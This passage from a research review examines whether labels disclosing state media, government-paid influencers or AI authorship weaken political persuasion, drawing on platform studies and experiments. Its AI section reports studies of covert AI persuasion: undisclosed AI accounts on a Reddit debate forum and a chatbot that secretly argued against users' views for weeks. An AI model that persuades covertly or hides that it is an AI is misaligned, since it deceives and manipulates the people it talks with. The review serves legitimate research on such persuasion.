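The share of critical comments fell from 19.6% to 16.1% on RT, rose from 27.9% to 44.8% on the Turkish channel TRT World, and barely changed on CGTN. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that TRT World's viewers were less likely to know that a government was behind the channel, so they learned something new from the notice. The discounting view would predict more criticism in that case.

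The researchers attribute RT's result to the loyalty of its regular audience, who may have dismissed the notice or rallied to the channel. Comments attacking RT itself became much rarer, and some users mocked the notices. But criticism may also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if casual viewers closed the video when they saw the notice and left mostly fans to comment.

The news also differed between the two periods. Militants in Syria shot down a Russian jet on 3 February, the day after the notices appeared, and the videos covered the pilot's death, among other subjects. Sympathy for the pilot could have softened comments on a Russian channel even without the notices. The researchers also could not tell which commenters were in the United States, the only country where the notices were visible. The study covered six days of videos and had no comparison channels, so it is better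 evidence that audiences differ than that the notices caused the differences.

### Account locations on X

On 22 November 2025, two and a half years after dropping its state media labels, X began showing the country or region where it believes each account operates. Anyone can see this by tapping the sign-up date on a profile. Ortutay (2025) reported in *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA* that users soon found many popular accounts posting as American supporters of Donald Trump were in South Asia, Africa or Eastern Europe. One with more than 580,000 followers gave its location as Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, but X placed it in Eastern Europe.

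The location X shows for an account does not establish whether a foreign state is behind it. Fortune (2025) found no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign governments, and many of them probably post about American politics for money. The locations can also be wrong. X showed the American author Hank Green as based in Japan, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted to errors from an outdated database, as Social Media Today reported. Bier later said an update would make the feature 99.99% accurate, a claim outsiders cannot check. Travel and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another country, can still produce false results. Some users also faked screenshots to accuse Americans of posting from abroad.

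Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, measured the effect of X's location feature. They compared two groups of politically engaged accounts that had claimed to be in the United States before the launch, the 4,100 that X placed abroad and 4,100 whose claim matched X's information. They followed both groups from seven weeks before the launch to fourteen weeks after it, and estimated the feature's effect as the change in the first group minus the change in the second. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the launch, which makes this estimate more credible than a before-and-after comparison.

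| Change among accounts that X placed abroad | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and replies they wrote | −13.1% | −15.0% to −11.2% |
| Reposts and replies received per post | −1.2% | −6.7% to +4.6% |
| Total reposts and replies received per week | −14.2% | −17.6% to −10.6% |

The exposed accounts posted less, while their audiences reacted to each post about as much as before. Audiences probably didn't change because X put the information on profile pages, and people reply to and share posts in their feed without opening the author's profile. Bier said that people had used the feature more than 360 million times, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything*, but X has hundreds of millions of users, so that is about one use per user. The few who looked could still have reacted strongly. If one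 reader in ten checked the profile and half of them then chose not to engage, engagement would fall by 5%, which is within the interval.

Several patterns suggest that the accounts cut back because exposure made deception less useful. Posting fell by 29% among accounts in Africa and 24% among those in Asia, but hardly at all among those in Europe, where an honest reason such as moving house is more plausible. It fell by 26% among accounts that had posted a lot about cryptocurrency and by 13% among those that had posted little about it. Replies to Americans also fell, and toxic replies fell more. But accounts that pay for X's blue tick reduced their posting by only 4%, and the accounts that made headlines often paid for it.

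Chuai and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from X's own enforcement. X had suspended 3.0% of the accounts it placed abroad, compared with 0.3% of the others, and does not publish the dates of suspensions. They also did not follow the accounts to other platforms, so some of the missing posts may have reappeared elsewhere. On average, these accounts published more scams than the others but no more partisan content, and a state-run operation with a budget and a mission might not respond as a spammer does to lost income.

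### Likes, shares and persuasion

None of these studies of live platforms measured people's opinions. Engagement is a reasonable guide to reach, because shares show a post to more people and algorithms promote posts that users react to.

Engagement is a poor measure of persuasion. After the notices appeared, RT's likes fell from 18.4 to 7.1 per thousand views, which reflects the behaviour of about 11 viewers in every thousand. More than 980 did not click "like" either before or after the notices, and they could have been persuaded, unmoved or repelled. A viewer who is persuaded but embarrassed by the label may stop clicking "like" and keep the opinion. Reposts and replies can also come from people who are angry with the post, and some do not come from ordinary users. The Oxford Internet Institute found that a small number of accounts, reposting in rapid bursts, produced a substantial share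 of the engagement with Chinese diplomats and state media.

A platform could measure persuasion directly by hiding its labels from a random sample of users for a few months, then surveying both them and users who still saw the labels. The experiment would also show whether people come to notice a label after seeing it many times or learn to ignore it.

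## Does disclosing government payment weaken an influencer?

People who have watched an influencer cook, travel and joke for a year have a reason to like that person that first-time viewers of CGTN lack, and they may still like the influencer after learning that a government is paying. Researchers call this attachment a parasocial relationship, in which followers feel that they know an influencer who does not know them. How much a payment notice weakens an influencer depends partly on how much of the influence comes from this attachment, and on whether the attachment lasts after followers learn of the payment.

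Political campaigns pay for influencers' bond with their followers. CNN (2024) reported on a $2.7 million digital campaign in which Priorities USA, a Democratic group, and a partner organisation hired 15 creators to encourage Latinos to vote. Its director said such creators "already have trust built up with their followers". CGTN has also built up trust with followers. *CGTN and its influencer studios*, an investigation on Substack, describes "Gisela", a journalist at CGTN's Spanish service who has 1.8 million TikTok followers. She mostly posts light entertainment, such as lip-syncs and jokes about fashion, but she has also tearfully recommended a film about the Nanjing Massacre that the Communist Party's propaganda department funded. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, CGTN had nearly 30 such presenters argue China's case, most of them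 on accounts that had not been openly political before.

### Trust first, politics later

The best evidence that this approach works comes from American domestic politics. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and asked randomly chosen groups to follow five creators each from August to December 2024. One group followed creators who mostly posted about subjects such as food, fashion and humour but occasionally covered a policy issue from a progressive angle. Another followed progressive creators who mostly covered politics, and a third followed creators who avoided politics. A control group got no recommendations, and another group received progressive policy messages by text and email.

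To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each fortnightly quiz they passed. The quizzes covered only the non-political parts of the videos. These participants reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group, and the main results are for this paid group.

Around election day, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held more liberal policy views than those who followed the non-political creators, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Part of this gap arose because the non-political group became more conservative, probably from spending more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well. Participants' donations to good causes in January are firmer evidence, because the result is the same whether followers of progressive creators are compared with the non-political group or the control group. Following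 progressive creators shifted donations towards liberal causes by about 10 percentage points. Followers of the mostly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Neither kind of progressive creator raised turnout.

The mostly apolitical and mostly political creators had similar effects, although only about 20% of the apolitical creators' videos were political, compared with 77% of the political creators'. Followers of the political creators also watched about a fifth more videos overall. If the videos people watched were typical of what these creators posted, followers of the political creators saw between four and five times as many political videos. Each political video from an apolitical creator therefore seems to have had several times the effect of one from a political creator. Chmel and colleagues attribute this to trust.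 Participants rated the apolitical creators as more trustworthy and informative, and opinions changed most among people who felt connected to the creators they followed.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The first political video someone sees on a subject probably changes their mind more than the fifteenth, whoever made it, so a small number of videos would have a larger average effect per video anyway. The videos also differed in more than the speaker. All the apolitical creators were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, a non-profit programme that supplied topics and checked facts, while 14 of the 20 political creators were not. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to feel connected to a creator, so those who felt connected may have been easier to persuade from the start.

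The Better Internet Initiative paid its fellows to make about ten policy videos each, so the results include the effects of sponsored political content. (Managers of the programme are among the co-authors, but they had no access to the data.) Because the researchers did not vary what viewers learned about the payment, the results show what a government might gain by paying popular creators but not how much disclosing the payment would reduce that gain.

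The bond between influencers and followers also has limits. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York of long-time commenters on Instagram influencers' posts. Loyal followers disengaged when those influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began.

### Borrowed voices

According to ASPI (2023), an Australian think tank, the Chinese Communist Party also cultivates foreign influencers who are willing to be "guided" towards its themes. It values them both for reaching audiences at home and for spreading propaganda overseas.

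McNamee and Liang, in *How Useful is a Useful Idiot?*, tested whether a foreign speaker is more persuasive. They showed about 4,800 people in mainland China and the United States videos in which either an American or a Chinese speaker praised China's political model and described feeling free and safe there. American viewers responded more to the American speakers, but Chinese viewers did not. The study appeared in a journal in March 2026 as *Authoritarian Persuasion at Home and Abroad*.

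In the TikTok experiment, by contrast, Chinese influencers persuaded Americans about as well as Western ones did. The subject of the videos may explain the difference, since viewers have more reason to question the source of a video that praises one-party rule than one that shows a fast train.

The implications of McNamee and Liang's result for disclosure depend on why Americans preferred the American speaker. A payment notice would remove the speaker's advantage if Americans had assumed that a compatriot had no connection to Beijing, but much of the advantage might survive if they simply found a compatriot easier to identify with. The experiment varied the speaker's nationality, so its result is consistent with either explanation.

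In a related experiment on Russia, *Propaganda That Doesn't Look Political*, Steffen and Klüser showed Americans a mock Instagram feed with lifestyle posts about "traditional values", openly pro-Russian political posts, or neutral posts. They argue that the lifestyle posts get around the scepticism that open propaganda provokes, but their conference abstract gives no results.

Some of these lifestyle influencers take state money. Alexandra Jost, who has more than 200,000 Instagram followers, calls her videos about Russian life "in no way political". Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Under the influence* reports that her 2023 tax return showed pay from TV Novosti, a legal entity that RT uses. Jost did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

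### What sponsorship labels do in advertising

Brands have paid influencers for years, and many countries require a notice such as "ad" or "paid partnership". Researchers have therefore tested payment notices far more often in advertising than in politics. The meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues covers 57 data sets with nearly 279,000 participants. The table compares its average results with the closest political equivalents.

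| Outcome | Effect of disclosing sponsorship | Political equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising content as advertising | Increase | Realising that a government paid |
| Understanding the intent to persuade | Increase | Realising what the government wants |
| Credibility of the message or speaker | Decrease | Belief in what the influencer says |
| Opinion of the speaker or platform | Decrease, significant only at the 10% level | Opinion of the influencer |
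| Opinion of the brand | Decrease | Opinion of the paying government |
| Intention to buy or act | No significant change | Willingness to vote, donate or sign |

The fall in opinion of the brand is a negative disclosure effect, but not necessarily a backlash.

Eisend and colleagues also found that recognising content as advertising helped people remember the brand but did not lower their opinion of it. Their opinion fell when they understood that the content was meant to persuade them. This part of the analysis rests on correlations between outcomes, so it is less secure than the averages, but it suggests that the wording of a disclosure matters. A small "paid partnership" tag on a food tour of Xinjiang might help viewers remember Xinjiang without making them warier. A label reading "Paid for by the Chinese government" would at least let them consider the government's motive.

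The effect of disclosure also depends on who is speaking. *This Post Is Sponsored* reports an experiment with Facebook's "Sponsored" label on posts by either a celebrity or a brand. The label made people draw on their knowledge of persuasion only when the celebrity had posted, presumably because people already know that a brand's own post is advertising. By the same reasoning, a notice about Chinese funding should have more effect on a popular traveller's video than on CGTN's, as the discounting view predicts.

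A disclosure can affect viewers only if they notice it. In *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies and concluded that few people notice sponsorship disclosures, but that the disclosures prompt those who do to think about persuasion. *Empty Transparency?* describes a similar result for politics, where people who noticed a label on a targeted Facebook post were better at recognising the post as an advert.

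### Naming a political paymaster

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same influencer video with and without a notice that a foreign government paid for it. The closest experiment, *Camouflaged propaganda* (Dai and Luqiu, 2020), used real newspaper adverts that the Chinese government had bought in the Washington Post and the Telegraph and that looked like ordinary news stories. Participants struggled to tell the adverts from news, whatever their education or media literacy. The adverts were more convincing when people took them for the newspaper's own reporting than when they appeared in a government-controlled outlet. When readers spotted an advert, they trusted the newspaper less.

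The comparison between outlets shows what Beijing gains by publishing in a reputable newspaper. A "paid for by China" notice might not cancel all of that gain, because the article would still appear in the Washington Post and readers might assume that an editor had approved it. An influencer's reputation could likewise preserve some of a paid video's persuasiveness after disclosure. But the newspaper lost trust, and influencers, who depend on their followers' trust, have even more to lose, which gives them a reason to refuse government money or hide it.

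Research on party politics suggests the same. *Online political adverts* (2024) reports three experiments in which British voters judged real Facebook adverts under different sponsors' names. Voters responded better to adverts that argued against their own side when the sponsor was an apparently non-partisan group than when it was the rival party. For an American who dislikes China, Beijing's name might have the same effect as a rival party's. However, the experiments measured reactions to the adverts, and people can dislike an advert that changes their mind.

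As in the commercial studies, people who notice that a government paid an influencer, and who understand why, will probably trust the video less on average. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Viewers are used to brands paying influencers, but payment by a foreign government is unusual and alarms many Americans, so disclosing it should have a stronger effect than an ordinary "ad" label. Yet opinions of China are more firmly held than opinions of a new product, so the same loss of credibility may change them less.

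The largest unknown is how loyal followers react to disclosure. Chmel and colleagues point out that these followers have the strongest bond with an influencer and are the hardest people to recruit for a survey. *Perceptions of Influencer Disclosure Ethics in the United States* (Bruns, 2026) summarises Martin Riedl's survey of about 900 American social media users. People who watched more influencers were less in favour of requiring paid political influencers to disclose their backing, perhaps because they had come to see such payments as normal. But people who oppose a disclosure rule can still react badly when they learn that a favourite creator works for the Russian government.

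An experiment could settle much of this by showing people the same influencer videos with no notice, a "paid partnership" notice, or a "paid for by the Chinese government" notice. With groups about as large as those in the free-choice arm of the TikTok experiment, it would reliably detect a notice that halved the influencers' effect of 0.21 points, but would probably miss one that cut the effect by a fifth.

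### Li Jingjing after exposure

Followers often learn about government money only after an influencer has built an audience. CGTN launched a Facebook page for its reporter Li Jingjing on 24 June 2020, weeks after Facebook announced its state media labels. The page introduced her as "A Chinese traveler & journalist". In 2021 the New York Times and the Associated Press reported that she worked for Chinese state media. According to *CGTN and its influencer studios*, she responded with a seven-and-a-half-minute video called "Who is Li Jingjing?", in which she presented her YouTube channel as personal and mentioned CGTN once.

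By late 2025 her Facebook page had more than 3.5 million followers, and a post about marching Chinese soldiers had received 66,000 likes. CGTN had promoted the page with at least 18 advertising campaigns, so these figures don't show that exposure did her no harm. On YouTube she had only 94,000 subscribers. It is unknown how large either audience would have been without the press reports, and nobody surveyed her followers before and after them.

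The case is better evidence of how little a late disclosure reaches viewers. The newspapers published the disclosure once, to their own readers. Li's accounts still describe her as a "Chinese journalist" and repost CGTN's videos without the broadcaster's logo. Her YouTube channel posted CGTN's version of an interview with the American streamer Hasan Piker, then replaced it within days with a copy that had a "Jingjing" logo. Someone who discovers her through an advert today may never come across the 2021 reports. Most Facebook pages of this kind have a "China state-controlled media" label, but on one typical post the label took up 0.3% of the screen.

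CGTN's behaviour suggests that it expects its videos to be less persuasive if viewers know who employs the presenter. It removes logos even from pages that already have the label, and the investigation found video studios mirroring images so that viewers could not easily read the text on microphones and identity badges. But CGTN may be wrong about its audience, or it may be trying to avoid restrictions on advertising.

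### Influencers who take no state money

Incerti and colleagues note that some pro-China influencers have no ties to the government, so they have no government payment to disclose. They can earn money from views instead. According to Chmel and colleagues, YouTube gives creators 55% of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos and 45% from short ones. A creator who finds that praise for Shenzhen gets more views than complaints about it has a financial reason to keep praising it. A truthful payment notice would have to name TikTok or YouTube, and it would apply equally to creators who criticise China.

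Labels that disclose payment miss other causes of bias. An enthusiast who never posts bad news about Norland may deserve as much skepticism as a hired promoter, but only the promoter would get a label.

Governments can also help influencers without paying them. They can advertise an influencer's page, have state accounts share the videos, or arrange access to places that other visitors can't film. Some of this happens without the influencer's knowledge. Influencers who are paid may not know where the money comes from. Two commentators who worked with Tenet Media, the Tennessee company that RT allegedly financed, said they didn't know the source of the money. A rule that relies on influencers to disclose their backers can't work when they don't know who those backers are.

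Payment labels apply only to paid videos, so unpaid creators limit how much labels can reduce the total influence of pro-China creators. As a rough calculation, suppose that a government paid for a fifth of that influence and that a clear label would halve the effect of a paid video. Labelling every paid video would then reduce the total by 10%. However, Integrity Institute's *Defining Online Paid Content* cites a 2023 study by Democracy Reporting International, which suggested that influencers properly disclosed only 30% to 35% of paid political content. At that rate the reduction would be about 3%, even if every viewer noticed the label. The true share of paid influence is unknown. If it were four fifths, labelling every paid video would cut the total by 40%.

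Extending the label to free trips and official help would cover more influencers, but also ordinary travel promotion. In a comment under the Substack investigation, the owner of a YouTube channel about Chinese food described working hard to avoid even the appearance of official support, while fellow creators in Thailand worked freely with tourism boards. A notice such as "travelled as a guest of the All-China Youth Federation" would at least give viewers a fact to weigh, though a creator who bought her own ticket would still have nothing to disclose.

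## Does knowing that an AI wrote or spoke the message weaken it?

Unlike a notice that a government paid an influencer, the label "AI-generated" doesn't reveal a motive. In most of the experiments that measured opinions, people changed their minds by about the same amount whether or not they believed the message came from an AI. The results differ more when researchers compare the AI with a different kind of human, or lead people to think it is politically biased.

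### One message under three labels

The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is the most direct test of an AI label on written political arguments. In June 2024 the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write four messages of about 100 words, each with two pieces of expert data and a quotation from an expert. They corrected the factual errors by hand. The messages argued against geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), against importing drugs, for paying college athletes, and for making social media platforms liable for harmful posts.

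The label was hard to miss. People in the AI group read that they would receive information "generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". They picked one of ten supposed models by number, and that number appeared above the text. The human-label group picked from ten supposed policy experts in the same way, and the unlabelled group picked from ten messages. Afterwards, almost 95% of the AI group believed that an AI had written what they read. At most a fifth of participants seem to have noticed Twitter's grey state media tags, which could explain why those tags had no effect, but an unnoticed label can't explain the lack of effect here.

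| Label | Average rise in support | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| No label | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |
| Human policy expert | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |

After adjusting for the topic and people's starting opinions, the researchers estimated that support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label. All the figures are on scales from 0 to 100, and none of the differences between labels is statistically significant.

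The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, but the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 1.73 points, nearly a fifth of the message's effect. Since 31% of the unlabelled group already thought an AI was the author, the label changed the beliefs of roughly 64% of readers. If only those readers were affected, the label could have reduced the message's effect on them by up to 2.7 points, more than a quarter.

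The experiment also had no control group that read no message. Participants answered the same question before and after the message and could see their earlier answer the second time, so part of the rise could come from that procedure. This would not bias the comparison between labels, but if the messages' true effect were only 7 points, a loss of 1.73 points would be about a quarter of it.

The comparison with the human label is compatible with a larger penalty, because its interval runs from −2.89 to +0.80. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed the label, the gap grew to −1.82 points and came close to significance (*p* = 0.063). Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one (−3.13 points, interval −5.80 to −0.46), a result that only just remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers found no such pattern by party,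 education, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI.

Several features of the experiment may have kept readers from discounting the messages. The label called the AI an expert, which could have offset doubts that a plain "AI-generated" label would have raised. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also detected no change in policy support when their notice named ChatGPT without calling it an expert, but they could not show that their article had persuaded anyone. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few Americans hold firm views, so that the messages could have an effect.

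The messages also relied on the authority of people. The one on college athletes cited the official revenue of college sports and quoted Jay Bilas, a former basketball player turned television analyst. A reader who distrusted the AI could still trust Bilas. An AI label might weaken a message more when its only source is its author, as with a bare claim about 4,000 jobs at Norland's port.

### Disliking an AI author

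Earlier research by Palmer and Spirling (2023) found that AI models can argue convincingly about politics but that "humans dislike AI authors", which seemed to predict that disclosure would clearly weaken a message. But they measured which arguments people preferred, and *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) notes that making people like a message more does not necessarily change their attitudes. A lower opinion of an AI does not always change behaviour either. In the experiment by Böhm and colleagues, people thought an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to follow its advice.

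*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a similar penalty in the United States and Britain. Participants imagined that a human campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about a political issue for a campaign whose position differed from theirs. Some versions of the scenario added that the campaigner or chatbot would use persuasion techniques and adapt its arguments to what the participant said. People judged the AI's outreach more harshly, but they were responding to a description of a conversation and saw no arguments that could have changed their opinion on the issue.

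People can also judge AI favourably. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes four experiments by Lu and Tormala in which people were more open to an opposing political view if they thought it came from an AI. They were also more willing to share counterarguments and look for more of them, and felt less animosity towards the other side. Perhaps an argument from an AI feels less like an attack by a political opponent. These outcomes are proxies for persuasion too, since someone can consider an argument fairly and still reject it.

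Teigen and colleagues, as cited by Noels and colleagues, found that labelling arguments as AI-generated can make them less persuasive. That doesn't necessarily contradict Gallegos and colleagues, whose interval includes a modest reduction. The effect may also vary with the subject and the wording of the label.

### Arguing with a chatbot

A chatbot can answer objections and adapt to the user, so knowing that it is an AI might matter more in conversation than in a fixed text. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had some of their 5,198 participants chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot introduced itself as a human to one group and as an AI to another. A third group watched a video of a teacher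 making the case, and the control group watched an unrelated video.

Chatting with the AI raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. The difference between the "human" and "AI" versions was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.033. That gives an interval of about ±0.065, so the "AI" version could still have been up to 18% less persuasive, as in the written experiment. The result makes it less likely that Gallegos and colleagues found no penalty only because they avoided polarised topics.

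Chen and colleagues questioned 3,412 of the participants again five weeks later. The chatbot's effect had fallen to 0.206, and the effect of the version that claimed to be human was 0.018 larger, a difference well within chance. Knowing that the speaker was an AI did not appear to start mattering over time. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from immediately after the chat, because the interval does not rule out that this knowledge removed up to about 45% of the remaining effect.

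If many people in the "human" group suspected a machine, the comparison would understate the effect of knowing that the source was an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, checked for this problem. Their 955 participants each named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, then debated it with GPT-4o for two rounds. The researchers described the debater as either an AI or an "expert", without stating that the expert was human. In the expert group, 45% later used words showing they thought they had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell.

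Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other beliefs fell by about 5. Whether the debater was presented as an AI or an expert made no significant difference, nor did giving the AI a more human conversational style. Excluding people who had suspected the debater was an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% compared with 42.7%), but the result was the same when the researchers assumed that the conversation had not changed any dropout's confidence.

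The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured the model in which identity and style had no effect by about 518,000 to 1. That figure exaggerates the evidence about identity alone, because the simpler model leaves out six terms: identity, style and the ways they might combine with each other and with the type of belief. Spread evenly over the six terms, the evidence is about 9 to 1 in favour of leaving out each one.

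Not every experiment found that identity was irrelevant, and the choice of human for comparison may partly explain the differences.

| Experiment | Subject | Identities compared | Which persuaded more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration policy | AI or human | No detectable difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other weak beliefs | AI or "expert" | No detectable difference |
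| Goel and colleagues | False beliefs | AI or human expert | Human expert |
| Tomaino and Jung | Everyday opinions | AI or another participant | AI |

The result from Goel and colleagues' (2025) working paper comes from a summary by Boissin and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that authorship labels have minimal effects. Both descriptions could be accurate if the human expert's advantage was small.

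*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) found that people argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed everyday opinions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they believed was either an AI or another participant. In both cases, an AI wrote the replies and argued against whatever position the participant had started with. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many thought that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in its code, so they apparently saw little point in arguing with it.

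Disclosure is supposed to prompt counterarguments. If an AI label instead discourages people from arguing, it could make a chatbot more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found no such advantage, possibly because people care more about immigration than about when to exercise, and may argue about it with anyone.

The comparison with "another participant" also favors the AI, because a stranger from an online survey has no special claim to know about exercise, whereas a human expert does. On this reading, people find an AI more credible than the stranger but less credible than the expert, so a label telling them that a message they thought was written by a person came from an AI could raise or lower persuasion, depending on which kind of person they had in mind.

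### The facts in the argument

A source label can change little if people respond mainly to an argument's content. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied an AI's instructions to test what makes its conversations about conspiracy theories persuasive. When the AI could not use facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When it could supply relevant facts and counterarguments but was not explicitly told to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably different from the drop with the standard persuasive instructions. Asking for shorter replies halved the length of the conversation without detectably reducing its effect.

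This supports the message view, but it does not show how people respond when they learn the AI's intent. The researchers changed the AI's goal, and a person who learns that a chatbot was instructed to change their mind may read the same facts differently.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), however, conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". In their account, knowing that they are talking to an AI makes people less receptive but doesn't cancel the chatbot's effect. People may particularly want a human source on health.

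Reactions to AI may also change as people use it more. Gallegos and colleagues published their results in February 2026 but collected their data on 1 and 2 July 2024, when 17% of their participants had never used a chatbot and another 27% used one less than once a month. They recommend repeating the study as public understanding of AI develops. Tomaino and Jung (2026) and Ballot and colleagues (2026) studied related questions with different designs and reached conflicting conclusions, so it remains unclear whether greater familiarity has made AI labels more or less damaging.

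### Conversations without a label

Participants in the largest comparison of human and AI persuaders were not told which they were talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI or a human. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In the first two experiments, the AI shifted opinions on British policy issues by about 14 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the elite debaters shifted them by about 8 points more.

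The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, or ask them to guess when the conversation ended. The result therefore shows how persuasive AI can be without disclosure, but not how much of that 14-point effect a label would remove. Many participants probably guessed anyway, because the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

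In one experiment, researchers limited the AI to replies about as long and as slow as a debater's. Participants then rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. If recognising an AI severely weakened its arguments, seeming more human should have made it more persuasive, but any such gain was smaller than the loss from making fewer claims. This is indirect evidence that recognising an AI doesn't severely weaken its arguments, though it can't rule out a moderate effect.

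Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI might become less persuasive if people learned to dismiss arguments they recognised as AI-generated, but they consider the evidence for this weak so far. Their data also suggest that people are poor at telling which arguments to dismiss. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An AI label wouldn't help people tell true claims from false ones, because it applies equally to every claim the AI makes.

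The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A disclosure that halved the AI's immediate effect would reduce it by about 6.5 points, but if it also halved the later effect, the reduction would be only about one point.

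These experiments all used text, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that spoken and face-to-face conversations may work differently. Someone who has been listening to a warm, familiar-sounding voice might react more strongly to learning that it is synthetic than a reader would to an AI label above a paragraph of statistics.

### Chatbots that hide their aim

An operator can conceal that a speaker is an AI, or disclose that it is an AI but conceal what it is trying to do. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses a discontinued field experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts joined discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. Users of the forum expect others to try to persuade them, so the accounts hid that they were AI more than they hid their aim to persuade.

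Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that hid its aim of persuading people. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

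Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

The two treatments differed in much more than what people knew, so this result doesn't show that admitting its purpose makes an AI far more persuasive. The open conversation was about the policy from start to finish, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to bring it up. Many people use chatbots mainly for recipes, homework or code, and may seldom mention economic policy. If only one user in ten had raised it, a 10-point effect on those users would have produced an average effect of 1 point across all users.

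The covert chatbot also had to be subtle, because a long list of statistics in reply to a passing remark would have exposed it. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that messages with fewer claims persuade less. Timing may matter too, since the effect of an argument heard weeks earlier has had longer to fade than the effect of a conversation that has just ended.

A test of disclosure would hold all of this constant and vary only whether people knew the chatbot's aim. For example, researchers could give two groups the same covert chatbot and tell only one group that it was set to argue against their view. They could also have an AI hold the same focused conversation with everyone but announce its purpose to only half of them. Velez and colleagues asked a different but useful question by comparing two ways of using a chatbot.

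Their answer limits how much a notice could achieve on a general-purpose chatbot. If covert persuasion shifts opinion by 1 point, a notice could prevent at most that 1-point shift. A shift that size could still decide a close vote if a chatbot with millions of users leaned the same way for everyone, but it is far smaller than the 10-point effects in some survey experiments. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that such experiments probably overstate the danger, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

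Chen and colleagues also stress that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Allowing for the cost of getting voters to engage, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but would be much harder to use on a large scale. Unlike the covert chatbot, an operator that messages strangers does not have to wait for them to mention politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. These operators still need people to reply, and a label at the start of a conversation might deter some from replying. Experiments that pay people to finish the conversation don't capture that effect.

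### Naming who runs the AI

Telling people that a chatbot is politically biased seems to make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people talked with an AI about a misconception they held, after milder or stronger treatments that led some of them to see it as biased. The AI was less persuasive when people saw it as biased. The stronger treatment also lowered ratings of the AI's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, willingness to repeat the exercise by 0.20 and general trust in chatbots by 0.10.

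This fits the discounting view better than the results for plain AI labels do. The label "AI-generated" gives people no reason to suspect a particular slant, while people warned about bias know which way to correct. Such a warning can also do harm when the AI is right. The AI in this experiment argued against misconceptions, so people who discounted it were more likely to keep a false belief.

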